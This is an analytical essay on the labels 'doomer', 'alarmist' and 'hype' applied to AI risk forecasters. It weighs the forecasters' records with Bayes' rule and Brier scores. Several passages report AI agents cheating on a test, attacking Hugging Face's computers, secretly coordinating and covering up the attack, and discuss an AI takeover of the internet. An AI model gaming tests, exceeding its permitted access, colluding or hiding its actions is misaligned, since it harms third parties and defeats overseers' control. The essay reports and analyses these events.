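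These exchanges fit the accuracy account well, but the authors chose which reactions to include, and people seldom reprint insults they receive. Elsewhere, one critic suggested that OpenAI could raise billions of dollars by reading the scenario aloud to investors. That is an odd charge against a man who had left the company in protest, but a forecast can help a company even if its author doesn't intend it to.

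The title of *AI 2027* also misled people. Its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI (their mode), but their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not, were somewhat later. The two differ because more things could delay AI progress than speed it up. The authors gave the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and widespread public unrest, each with a 30 percent chance. None is likely enough to put in the story, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. A reader who takes 2027 as a deadline will therefore decide that the forecast has failed earlier than the authors' figures justify.

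In November 2026 the same group predicted that AI able to match a laboratory's researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The programmer and blogger Alex Wennerberg responded by calling them "AI prophets of doom". A preliminary score added in July to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had put AI progress at about 75 percent of the scenario's pace, so the label did not follow a failed prediction. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) assumed that the forecasters were sincere and declined to judge whether they were right.

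### A serious chance of catastrophe

People in even more varied positions warned about the danger. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, said in 2023 that the chance of AI destroying humanity was between 10 and 50 percent, according to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Amodei has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Coxon, after resigning, wrote that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In a letter to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, gave no number but wrote that AI had reached a critical threshold and that the companies must pause to avoid disaster.

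The clearest use of "alarmist" came from Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, who accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" to AI in a letter dated October 5, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’*).

| Forecaster | Claim | Label | Who applied it, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | 25% chance that AI goes very badly | "alarmist" | Moreno, October 2026: Amodei spreads panic while inviting the public to invest |
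| Jacob Coxon, resigned employee | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade (September 2026) | "doomer" | A Fortune headline, September 2026: a description, with no argument attached |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, nonprofit researcher | Human-level AI most likely in 2027 (April 2025) | "prophets of doom" | Wennerberg, November 2026: few people outside a small community take the group seriously |
| Benjamin Todd, nonprofit researcher | Significant chance of human-level AI by 2030 (March 2025) | "hype" | Unnamed readers, after publication: he had believed the chief executives |
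| Geoffrey Hinton, Turing Award winner | 10–50% chance that AI destroys humanity (2023) | no clear example | |
| Bernie Sanders, politician | AI has reached a critical threshold and companies must pause | no clear example | |

The last two rows are weak evidence of gentler treatment. People have surely called both men doomers online, and Hinton gave his figure in 2023, when the insult was probably less common. Sanders also relied on other people's words. He quoted OpenAI's promise to halt development at a critical threshold and the head of the CIA's description of AI models as "almost like a doomsday device", which is at least as dramatic as anything in Coxon's thread.

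Amodei and Hinton are the most useful pair to compare because their numbers overlap. A critic who thought Amodei's 25 percent absurd should find Hinton's range nearly as absurd, but Moreno chose to criticize Amodei, who has a company to promote. This looks like evidence for the identity account. It isn't evidence of mere prejudice, though, because a senator has more reason to write to Amodei, who runs a leading AI developer and has proposed rules for the industry, than to a retired professor.

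Some critics objected mainly to how people expressed the warnings. In *Some of All Fears* (2026), the commentator Andrew Sharp called anxiety about AI rational but the ten days of conversation after Coxon's resignation "absurd and irresponsible". Wennerberg complained that Hubinger had announced the possibility of extinction as cheerfully as if it were office trivia. He found the opposite fault in the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who had buried his estimate in a long post full of dry qualifications. Shlegeris had put the chance that AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally within a year at perhaps 20 percent. Readers can dismiss a forecaster as hysterical for sounding too excited or as insincere for sounding calm, whatever the evidence for the forecast.

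### One chief executive, several labels

Amodei's demands changed a good deal during 2026, so his case can show whether the labels changed too. In January he wrote that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. In a June essay he asked for policy to catch up, warning that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology. On September 12 he called for a slowdown.

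Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, while trying to cheat on a test. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a persistent network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

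Anthropic's CEO proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, which Anthropic committed to at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said this did not mean halting the training of models. He had thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much. Studying them for signs of danger, he said, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, recorded quick support from Altman and Elon Musk.

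The labels came well before this demand. When Anthropic raised the idea of a globally coordinated pause in June, Philstar (2026) reported that people in the industry and White House officials already accused it of overstating the risks to slow its rivals. In July the Washington Examiner described Amodei as a "prophetic CEO" who tells Americans that their fears are justified. In August the investor Gavin Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Baker was speaking on the podcast that David Sacks co-hosts, and Fortune (2026) reported that he took this secondhand remark as proof of a "maximalist" vision in which Anthropic and the government alone control access to the technology. Amodei replied on X that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises and that the best answer to critics was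 "actually curing cancer", according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026).

Critics therefore can't have been reacting only to his call for a slowdown. They may also have been reacting to his claims about risk, which he had made for years, or to his company's success. Semafor noted that Anthropic's revenue had grown 14-fold in the second quarter, to more than $11.5 billion.

Amodei wrote that he had been accused of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture", the last meaning that a company bends regulation to its own advantage. These charges don't fit together easily, and after September critics made all of them and more:

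- **The warning is advertising.** Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that Anthropic already has a marketing department, called "existential risk", and that slowing the frontier works as a moat, a barrier that keeps competitors out.
- **The warning is sincere but self-serving.** Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believed that Amodei meant what he wrote, but noted that he was "not worried enough to delay going public" and that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic.
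- **The warning is too mild.** The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, his review of the January essay, had objected that Amodei spoke of "autonomy" when he meant that AI might take over and everyone might die.
- **The company is itself a danger.** In November, just before Anthropic sold shares to the public, Nobel and Turing Award winners signed a statement against it, as Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported. One co-signer was Beff Jezos, the pen name of a leading effective accelerationist.

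Karpf gave the most detailed reasons. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and Karpf replied that those supervisors work because a government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He predicted that evaluators who had a desk at Anthropic but earned a fraction of its salaries would eventually apply for jobs there. He likened the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, whose books it failed to police. His argument is about identity, but it is also a checkable argument about a policy, and it has no bearing on whether a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

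In his letter, Moreno wrote that he could not understand how Amodei could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning them that the product "could ultimately lead to their extinction". He cited Coxon, Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent, Amodei's estimate of 25 percent, and Amodei's remark on CNN that he agreed with Coxon on far more than he disagreed. From these he concluded that Amodei's "instinct is to wreak havoc" on public discussion. He also complained that the "panic-inducing commentary" left out how AI could defend Americans against the threats it described.

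Stan's account of the letter contains no argument that 25 percent is too high. If the figure is about right, the public should hear it, and a seller who kept quiet would be behaving worse. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) explains that securities law also requires a company to tell buyers what could go wrong. Investors read the warning and still bought $81.3 billion of shares, but that doesn't show they disbelieved it. Refusing to buy would not protect anyone from extinction, so a selfish investor can ignore that outcome and consider only what the shares will be worth if things go well.

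A different contradiction, between believing the warning and continuing to build AI, is harder for Amodei to escape. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made the point in July, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including some company leaders, asked Washington to support tools for pacing AI development. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote, in a post quoted by The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Joe Benton, who had just left Anthropic's safety staff, said his colleagues' answer was that less careful people would take their place if they stopped. Amodei has long given a version of this answer. It may be a good reason or a convenient one, and outsiders can't tell which from a company's behavior.

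Moreno's complaint also weakens Trent's. If talk of extinction should put investors off, it is unlikely to work as an advertisement for shares. Both critics could be partly right, since a warning may impress some buyers and frighten others, but anyone who dismisses the warning as marketing needs evidence that it increases sales. Lennard mentioned in passing that AI stocks fell during the September warnings.

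### Critics on the left and right

Three magazines published sharply different articles about these warnings on September 14, 2026. In the left-wing *Intercept*, Lennard called existential risk a "highly convenient" way for executives to avoid the known harms of AI. She noted that the warnings came as opposition to data centers was growing and schools were banning AI from classrooms. She did not accuse the executives of lying, and said it didn't matter what they believed. Paris Marx, another critic on the left, has gone further, describing the apocalypse as a "science fictional storyline" that makes the companies' products look more capable and their ordinary harms less important. When Wennerberg asked at Marx's book talk why opponents of data centers had so little to do with people worried about extinction, the audience laughed.

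On the right, Dragu asked in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm* (*The New American*, 2026) whether a decade of warnings was "an excuse for global control". The Washington Examiner complained more narrowly that Amodei's fears would crush his competitors. Both worry that alarm will produce too much regulation. Lennard worries that government will do too little, because she thinks alarm about the future takes attention from harms that call for action now. Karpf shares her distrust of AI companies and wants agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission to enforce the law against them more aggressively.

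Both sides say the warning serves the people who give it, but they disagree about what those people gain. Neither argument shows that the warning is false. A company could profit from a true warning about its own product, as a locksmith does from a true warning about burglars. Attention to data centers also doesn't make a dangerous swarm of agents less likely.

*Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), published in *The Nation*, also on the left, applied the insulting label to people who dismiss the risk, and urged readers to be afraid and "regulate aggressively". Futrelle based this case on the summer's events. Independent investigators had found that about 1,200 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack and built secret message boards to plan it and the attempts to cover it up. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way"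 to a full takeover by AI.

"Denier" has much the same fault as "doomer", because it presents doubt about a forecast as a defect of character. Futrelle gives good evidence that AI agents can coordinate and deceive, which should make a skeptic less confident. But a person could accept every detail of the incident and reasonably remain unsure whether extinction within the decade is likely. His article also makes a simple political version of the identity account harder to defend, because two left-wing magazines published nearly opposite judgments of the same warnings on the same day.

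### Whether to report a forecaster's ties

A critic might defend this attention to identity by saying that readers who can't check a forecast need to know who made it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has studied public debate about technology for two decades, gave the fullest version of this argument in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. She thinks reporters quote warnings of catastrophe without mentioning the two overlapping movements behind many of them, effective altruism and rationalism. The rationalist movement aims to improve people's reasoning and grew up around the LessWrong forum and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky.

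Weiss-Blatt's evidence is mostly about money and influence. She holds three donors responsible for hundreds of organizations concerned with existential risk from AI. They are Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who has since been convicted of crimes. She objects to calling the Future of Life Institute, which lobbies for strict regulation, a small nonprofit, because it received a cryptocurrency donation of more than half a billion dollars in 2021. She also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as writing that the forum's ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies.

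She says that when a story evokes fear of out-of-control AI, reporters should ask who is warning, what ideas shaped the warning and who pays for the work. She also asks newsrooms to stop presenting the future as a choice between utopia and apocalypse, avoid language that gives AI human motives, and quote balanced sources who supply evidence. She says the aim is to show the networks that produce warnings, without denouncing each one.

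This advice is reasonable, and the last three steps would improve stories whatever the source's affiliations. But Weiss-Blatt applies the first step mainly to one side. As Alexander notes, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and says he isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. Readers should know that too. Weiss-Blatt also calls the movement's scenarios "riddled with holes" but gives no examples. Her essay never mentions Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, the two most eminent scientists to give the warning and the ones whose warnings are hardest to explain by donations from Moskovitz.

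Alexander's essay is the main reply to arguments that people warn about AI out of self-interest. He observes that people outside the AI companies are as worried as those inside. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or higher. Kokotajlo and Coxon gave the warning after leaving jobs that would have made them rich. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he had no job in technology.

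These facts are strong evidence against the theory that companies invented the danger to sell shares. They are much weaker evidence against Weiss-Blatt's theory, which is about a community. The 2013 discussion was a long debate about the strategy of Yudkowsky's institute, and Yudkowsky took part, so it supports her account of where Amodei's views developed. The survey is better evidence against her theory, because most academic researchers do not belong to either movement, though some may have absorbed their ideas. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Weiss-Blatt lists him among the leading figures of rationalism.

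Reporting a person's ties is different from calling the person a doomer. Opponents of the word argue that it turns a belief into an identity. Someone who says "On the evidence I have seen, I think this is likely" can revise that view next week. Once that person is a doomer, revising it looks like leaving a group, and people on both sides begin to defend their group instead of their estimates. These opponents prefer "people who put the risk above 80 percent", or whatever the speaker means, and see the extra length as an advantage because it discourages talk about people when the subject should be arguments.

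Critics reply that they need some short name, because the public has to be able to refer to people who spend tens of millions of dollars a year on a political program. "AI safety" also covers researchers who don't want anything close to a halt. Yudkowsky suggested "AI notkilleveryoneism", but it never caught on. "AI pessimist" sounds neutral but would include Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who are very pessimistic about AI and scornful of the people who fear extinction. Some people who work on AI risk use "doomer" among themselves without meaning it as an insult.

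The critics are right that a label is convenient, since opponents will name a movement that can't agree on its own name. But a label for a political program is useful mainly for discussing that program, and it is not evidence that Kokotajlo's dates or Hinton's probability are wrong.

### How much a warning is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much a speaker's identity should matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that some danger is real, and then hears someone warn of it. How far the reader should revise that estimate depends on how likely this speaker would be to give the warning if the danger were real, and how likely if it were not.

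Take a habitual warner, who would speak up with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not. All these figures are invented. In 1,000 such situations the danger is real in 100, and the speaker warns in 90 of them. It is unreal in the other 900, and the speaker warns in 540 of those. Of the 630 warnings, 90 are correct:

P(danger | warning) = (0.10 × 0.9) / (0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 14%

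A reluctant warner might speak up with probability 0.5 if the danger were real and only 0.05 if it were not. This speaker misses half of the real dangers but seldom raises a false alarm:

P(danger | warning) = (0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.05 / 0.095 ≈ 53%

The same sentence from two people can therefore justify very different conclusions, because the ratio of the two probabilities is 1.5 for the habitual warner and 10 for the reluctant one.

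| Speaker | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | Reader's estimate after a warning | Reader's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual warner | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% | 3% |
| Reluctant warner | 0.5 | 0.05 | 53% | 6% |
| Warns regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% | 10% |

This partly supports the defenders of labels. If "doomer" means someone who would predict catastrophe whatever the evidence, a reader is right to give that person's latest prediction little weight. But the estimate in the first row still rises from 10 to 14 percent, and it would stay at 10 even if the speaker were equally likely to warn whether or not there was danger. A warning should lower the estimate only if the speaker is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. Hardly anyone behaves like that, so "a doomer said it" is almost never a reason to think the danger less likely. A critic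 who concludes from "he always says this" that the warning is false has made a mistake in arithmetic. If a habitual warner gives no warning, that should be quite reassuring.

A speaker's interests change the two probabilities. If warnings attract investors, as Trent believes, a chief executive has a reason to give them even when there is no danger, which pushes the ratio toward 1. If warnings frighten investors, as Moreno supposes they would, the executive has a reason to keep quiet, so a warning is stronger evidence of danger. Leaving a well-paid job to give the warning probably rules out some false alarms, though not honest mistakes.

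Weiss-Blatt's point about networks matters most when a reader combines several warnings. If five habitual warners reach their views independently, and each warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, their combined ratio is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which raises a 10 percent estimate to about 46 percent. If four of them are repeating the fifth, the estimate should stay at about 14 percent, where one warning would put it. A newspaper that quotes five people from one community as if they were independent misleads its readers, and it could correct this by reporting their connections. The same arithmetic applies to investors who dismiss the danger on one another's podcasts.

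All of this applies when the reader has only the forecaster's word. When a forecaster also publishes the reasoning, anyone able to check it can give much less weight to who wrote it. Peter Johnson found the flaw in the *AI 2027* timeline by examining the model, and the flaw would have been just as serious if a professor with no opinion about doom had built the model.

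## How the forecasts and the dismissals have turned out

By December 2026 a fair number of dated predictions about AI had come due. Most concern AI systems' scores on benchmarks (standard tests of what they can do) or AI companies' revenue and how widely people use their products. Most of the predictions that drew the harshest labels are still unresolved. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave AI companies about a 50 percent chance of automating AI research by the end of 2028, and nothing that happened in 2026 could prove that estimate right or wrong. Amodei put the chance of AI going very badly at 25 percent but gave no date.

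### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the probability someone gave, p, and the outcome, o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst. Suppose an enthusiast gives an event a probability of 0.6, a skeptic gives it 0.1, and someone with no view either way gives it 0.5.

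| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the event happens, the enthusiast looks much wiser, but one event settles little. An event with a true chance of 30 percent still happens fairly often, and a forecast of 10 percent is closer to that chance than the enthusiast's 60 percent. Over many similar events, the enthusiast scores better only if more than 35 percent of them happen. It would take roughly a hundred independent events to tell whether the true rate is 30 percent or 40 percent.

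The last row also shows why nobody can mark a median date right or wrong. Kokotajlo's 50 percent forecast will score 0.25 at the end of 2028 whatever happens. Scoring him properly would also require his probabilities for other years.

### AI 2027 against events

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared actual AI progress with the scenario in *AI 2027*, which they co-wrote. They estimated that progress overall had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Averaging all 15 of the predictions they checked gave a higher figure, 75%, but seven of those were about computing power, which they thought was too much weight for one subject.

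| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Leading company's annualized revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

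The last outcome comes from Todd, who compared the scenario with Anthropic's revenue.

On one of the most important measures, the forecast could count as a success or a failure, depending on which version is used. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. By February, progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the forecasters' April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve they had published, which contained an error. A strict grader should use the published curve, since readers saw that one.

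A later update by the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at 70 to 90 percent. The update dropped older predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, which may explain part of the rise. The group also conceded some clear misses. The scenario had China's government merging its AI projects and putting heavy resources into computing power by mid-2026, which apparently did not happen. The group called its forecast of public concern about AI its biggest error, though it wondered whether it had chosen a bad survey to measure that concern.

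Authors have a reason to judge their own forecasts generously, but these authors published the underlying numbers. Progress slower than the scenario's is roughly what they should have expected, since their median dates were later than the scenario's. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, AI would reach the stage they call Automated Coder in mid-2027. At that stage, a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

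Marking each detail of the story right or wrong would be less fair. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland said that the authors had to choose specific goals for their fictional AI, even though they gave those goals a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. A detail like that will probably turn out wrong even if the authors judged its probability correctly.

### Kokotajlo's earlier predictions

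Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, is a better test because the dates for nearly all its forecasts have passed. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) extracted 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 of them right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. Accuracy fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024. The grader spent about an hour on this, relied mostly on intuition, and revised several scores after talking to Lifland, so the exact totals are not very reliable.

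In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) goes through Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier scenario with him. More than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo predicted that companies would stop boasting about the size of their models and would instead let them run for longer in teams before answering, which is close to how AI agents now work. He also predicted that chatbots would earn back their training costs by 2023 and that useful AI assistants would arrive in 2026. But he expected no growth in economic output from AI by 2026, which does not fit the view that he exaggerates everything.

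He was wrong about chip factories, which took longer to build than he expected, and about video games, which he thought would be central to training agents. He was most wrong about a social harm, expecting AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate systems for separate political groups. Nothing on that scale happened. He told Collier that he had been lucky to get some of the exact years right.

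His dates for human-level AI have changed considerably. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists them, defining human-level AI as a system that matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of intellectual work.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | 52 |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | 30 |
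| August 2021 | 2029 | 8 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 5 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | 3 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 5 |

The first two are reconstructed from the probabilities he gave for 2040. A critic could fairly point out that he put human-level AI five years away in late 2022 and still did three years later. News reports in January 2026 overstated the delay by comparing his earlier most likely year with his new median. His median had moved about two and a half years later since *AI 2027* came out.

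He then shortened his median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Somebody who announced a date out of habit or for publicity would have little reason to spend a year moving it later and then move it earlier again. But the revisions also show that the evidence for any particular year is weak, so a policy that depends on one exact date would be unwise.

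### Experts, superforecasters and worried forecasters

Judging whether such people forecast better or worse than others requires comparing answers to similar questions. The largest early comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in various dangers or superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. These include four on tests of AI's abilities, where both groups had thought the actual results unlikely.

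| What AI achieved | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question, those probabilities give Brier scores of about 0.84 and 0.95, both very poor. But the four results are not independent tests, because the same language models improved at all four tasks, and anyone who underestimated the models in general would miss every question.

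The specialists may have done better than the superforecasters on AI because they expect more from technology in general, rather than because they are more skilled at forecasting. On green technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the specialists more so. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Across all the questions in the specialists' fields, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple formula that extended existing trends.

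A survey of predictions about AI in 2025 comes closest to testing how well the people whom critics call doomers forecast AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and the survey's organizers, calls the 421 respondents "pretty doom-y". Three-quarters of them saw more than a 10 percent chance that AI better and cheaper than people at every task would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Half expected such AI by 2030.

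| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, ordinary computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
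| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The survey's respondents forecast benchmark results well but almost everything else poorly. They underestimated revenue by nearly half, whereas people swept up in hype should have overestimated it. One respondent, who scored the same survey in Planned Obsolescence, had forecast somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. The respondents also overestimated public alarm, expecting about three times as many Americans to worry about technology as actually did.

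Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for the models' ability to act on their own, and 30 percent for biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. The medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent each time. The largest error was the forecast for biological and similar weapons, where respondents underestimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its danger rating. Three questions are too few to conclude much.

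Forecasts of FrontierMath scores allow a rough comparison between the worried respondents and people who are seldom given these labels. In August 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which includes scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters, forecast the best score at the end of 2026. Todd, who took part, predicted 32 percent, which was higher than most of the panel. AI had passed that by the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent by September 2026. The worried respondents, who made their forecasts before the panel did, had predicted 40 percent by the end of 2025. The two surveys may have counted different results, but the gap between their forecasts is large.

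The panel's later forecasts also underestimated the pace of progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. METR published a result of just over 3 hours while the survey was still open. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, but according to Todd, the companies passed $100 billion in July.

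Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when an executive said something would happen in six months, a reader should have expected it in six to eighteen. He chose which forecasts to compare, and the result vindicates him, but survey results mostly match his findings on benchmarks. This is a problem for the accuracy account, because on short-term questions about capabilities, people in the groups that critics accused of hype were often more accurate than people in groups that critics seldom accuse. A critic can still reply that a forecast may come true even if it was badly supported.

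### The dismissals, by the same rule

Judging the dismissals requires knowing what AI could do by late 2026. Todd reports that AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, and that it had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. In late 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that this kind of achievement would come in about 2054. Kokotajlo testified that AI was writing almost all the code at the leading companies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that AI was probably level with superforecasters, and Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between ten professionals and a team of ten AI programs.

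AI abilities remained uneven. Claude Opus 4.7 first finished the children's game *Pokémon Red* in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Todd found no large effect on employment or economic output.

David Sacks's August 2025 post has held up better than his opponents usually admit. He was right that no company had pulled far ahead, and Lifland and Kokotajlo later conceded that the race was closer than they had predicted. His claim that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself", as reprinted by Marginal Revolution, is still defensible on jobs.

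His main conclusion, that the doomers had been wrong, did not follow. *AI 2027* placed the rapid self-improvement of AI in 2027, so the absence of a runaway leader in August 2025 was consistent with both his view and the doomers'. A forecast that gave a 5 percent chance of a runaway leader by then would have received a Brier score of 0.0025, close to the perfect score of 0.

Sacks also wrote that models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function" and needed constant prompting and checking. That is hard to maintain after the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, which the agents planned among themselves. He could answer that they were still pursuing a goal people had given them, a high score on a test, but many doomers were worried that AI would pursue such goals by means nobody wanted, as these agents did.

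Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, went further than Sacks and declared near-term human-level AI "disproven". *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* compared this to being warned in November 2019 that Covid was coming, then calling it a false alarm in February 2020 because nobody you knew had it. The comparison assumes that the danger is real, which is in dispute, but it is right about the timing, because a forecast for 2027 or 2030 can't fail in 2025.

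Prominent critics of AI hype seldom gave a date and a probability together. Todd recalls that when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make this sort of progress in mathematics, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". That dismissal scores 0.98 if Marcus meant a probability of 1 percent, but it can't be scored if he meant only that Schmidt had no good evidence. Todd, whom readers had accused of believing hype, gave a 7 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. If the September solution stands, his forecast was too skeptical and scores 0.86.

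Some critics made testable claims. In August 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that this had probably been true at the time but that AI was now close. In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), another skeptic predicted that AI would not be meaningfully improving itself by the end of 2027. That prediction is still open, as is Yann LeCun's 2024 view that human-level AI was about a decade away.

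In June 2026, months before that autumn's results, a group of mathematicians urged the public not to believe the hype about AI's abilities. In their declaration, quoted by Mind Matters, they made the narrower point that companies were using particular mathematical tasks to advertise general reasoning. The autumn proofs don't refute this, since a machine could prove a famous theorem and still reason poorly about a patient or a contract. But they do make the broader advice look badly timed. The European Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) acknowledged that mathematicians disagreed about the declaration.

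### The letter to Ursula von der Leyen

The clearest case of an official being accused of AI hype is that of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In a budget speech in May 2025, she said that AI had been expected to approach human reasoning only around 2050, and that "now we expect this to happen already next year". In November, 73 scientists asked her in a letter to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). The letter had more than 200 signatures within a week, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025).

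The letter, reproduced in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), called her statement "unscientific and inaccurate". The signatories had learned from the Commission, after a lengthy process, that she had relied on remarks by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. They described these remarks as marketing driven by profit and ideology "rather than empirical evidence and formal proof".

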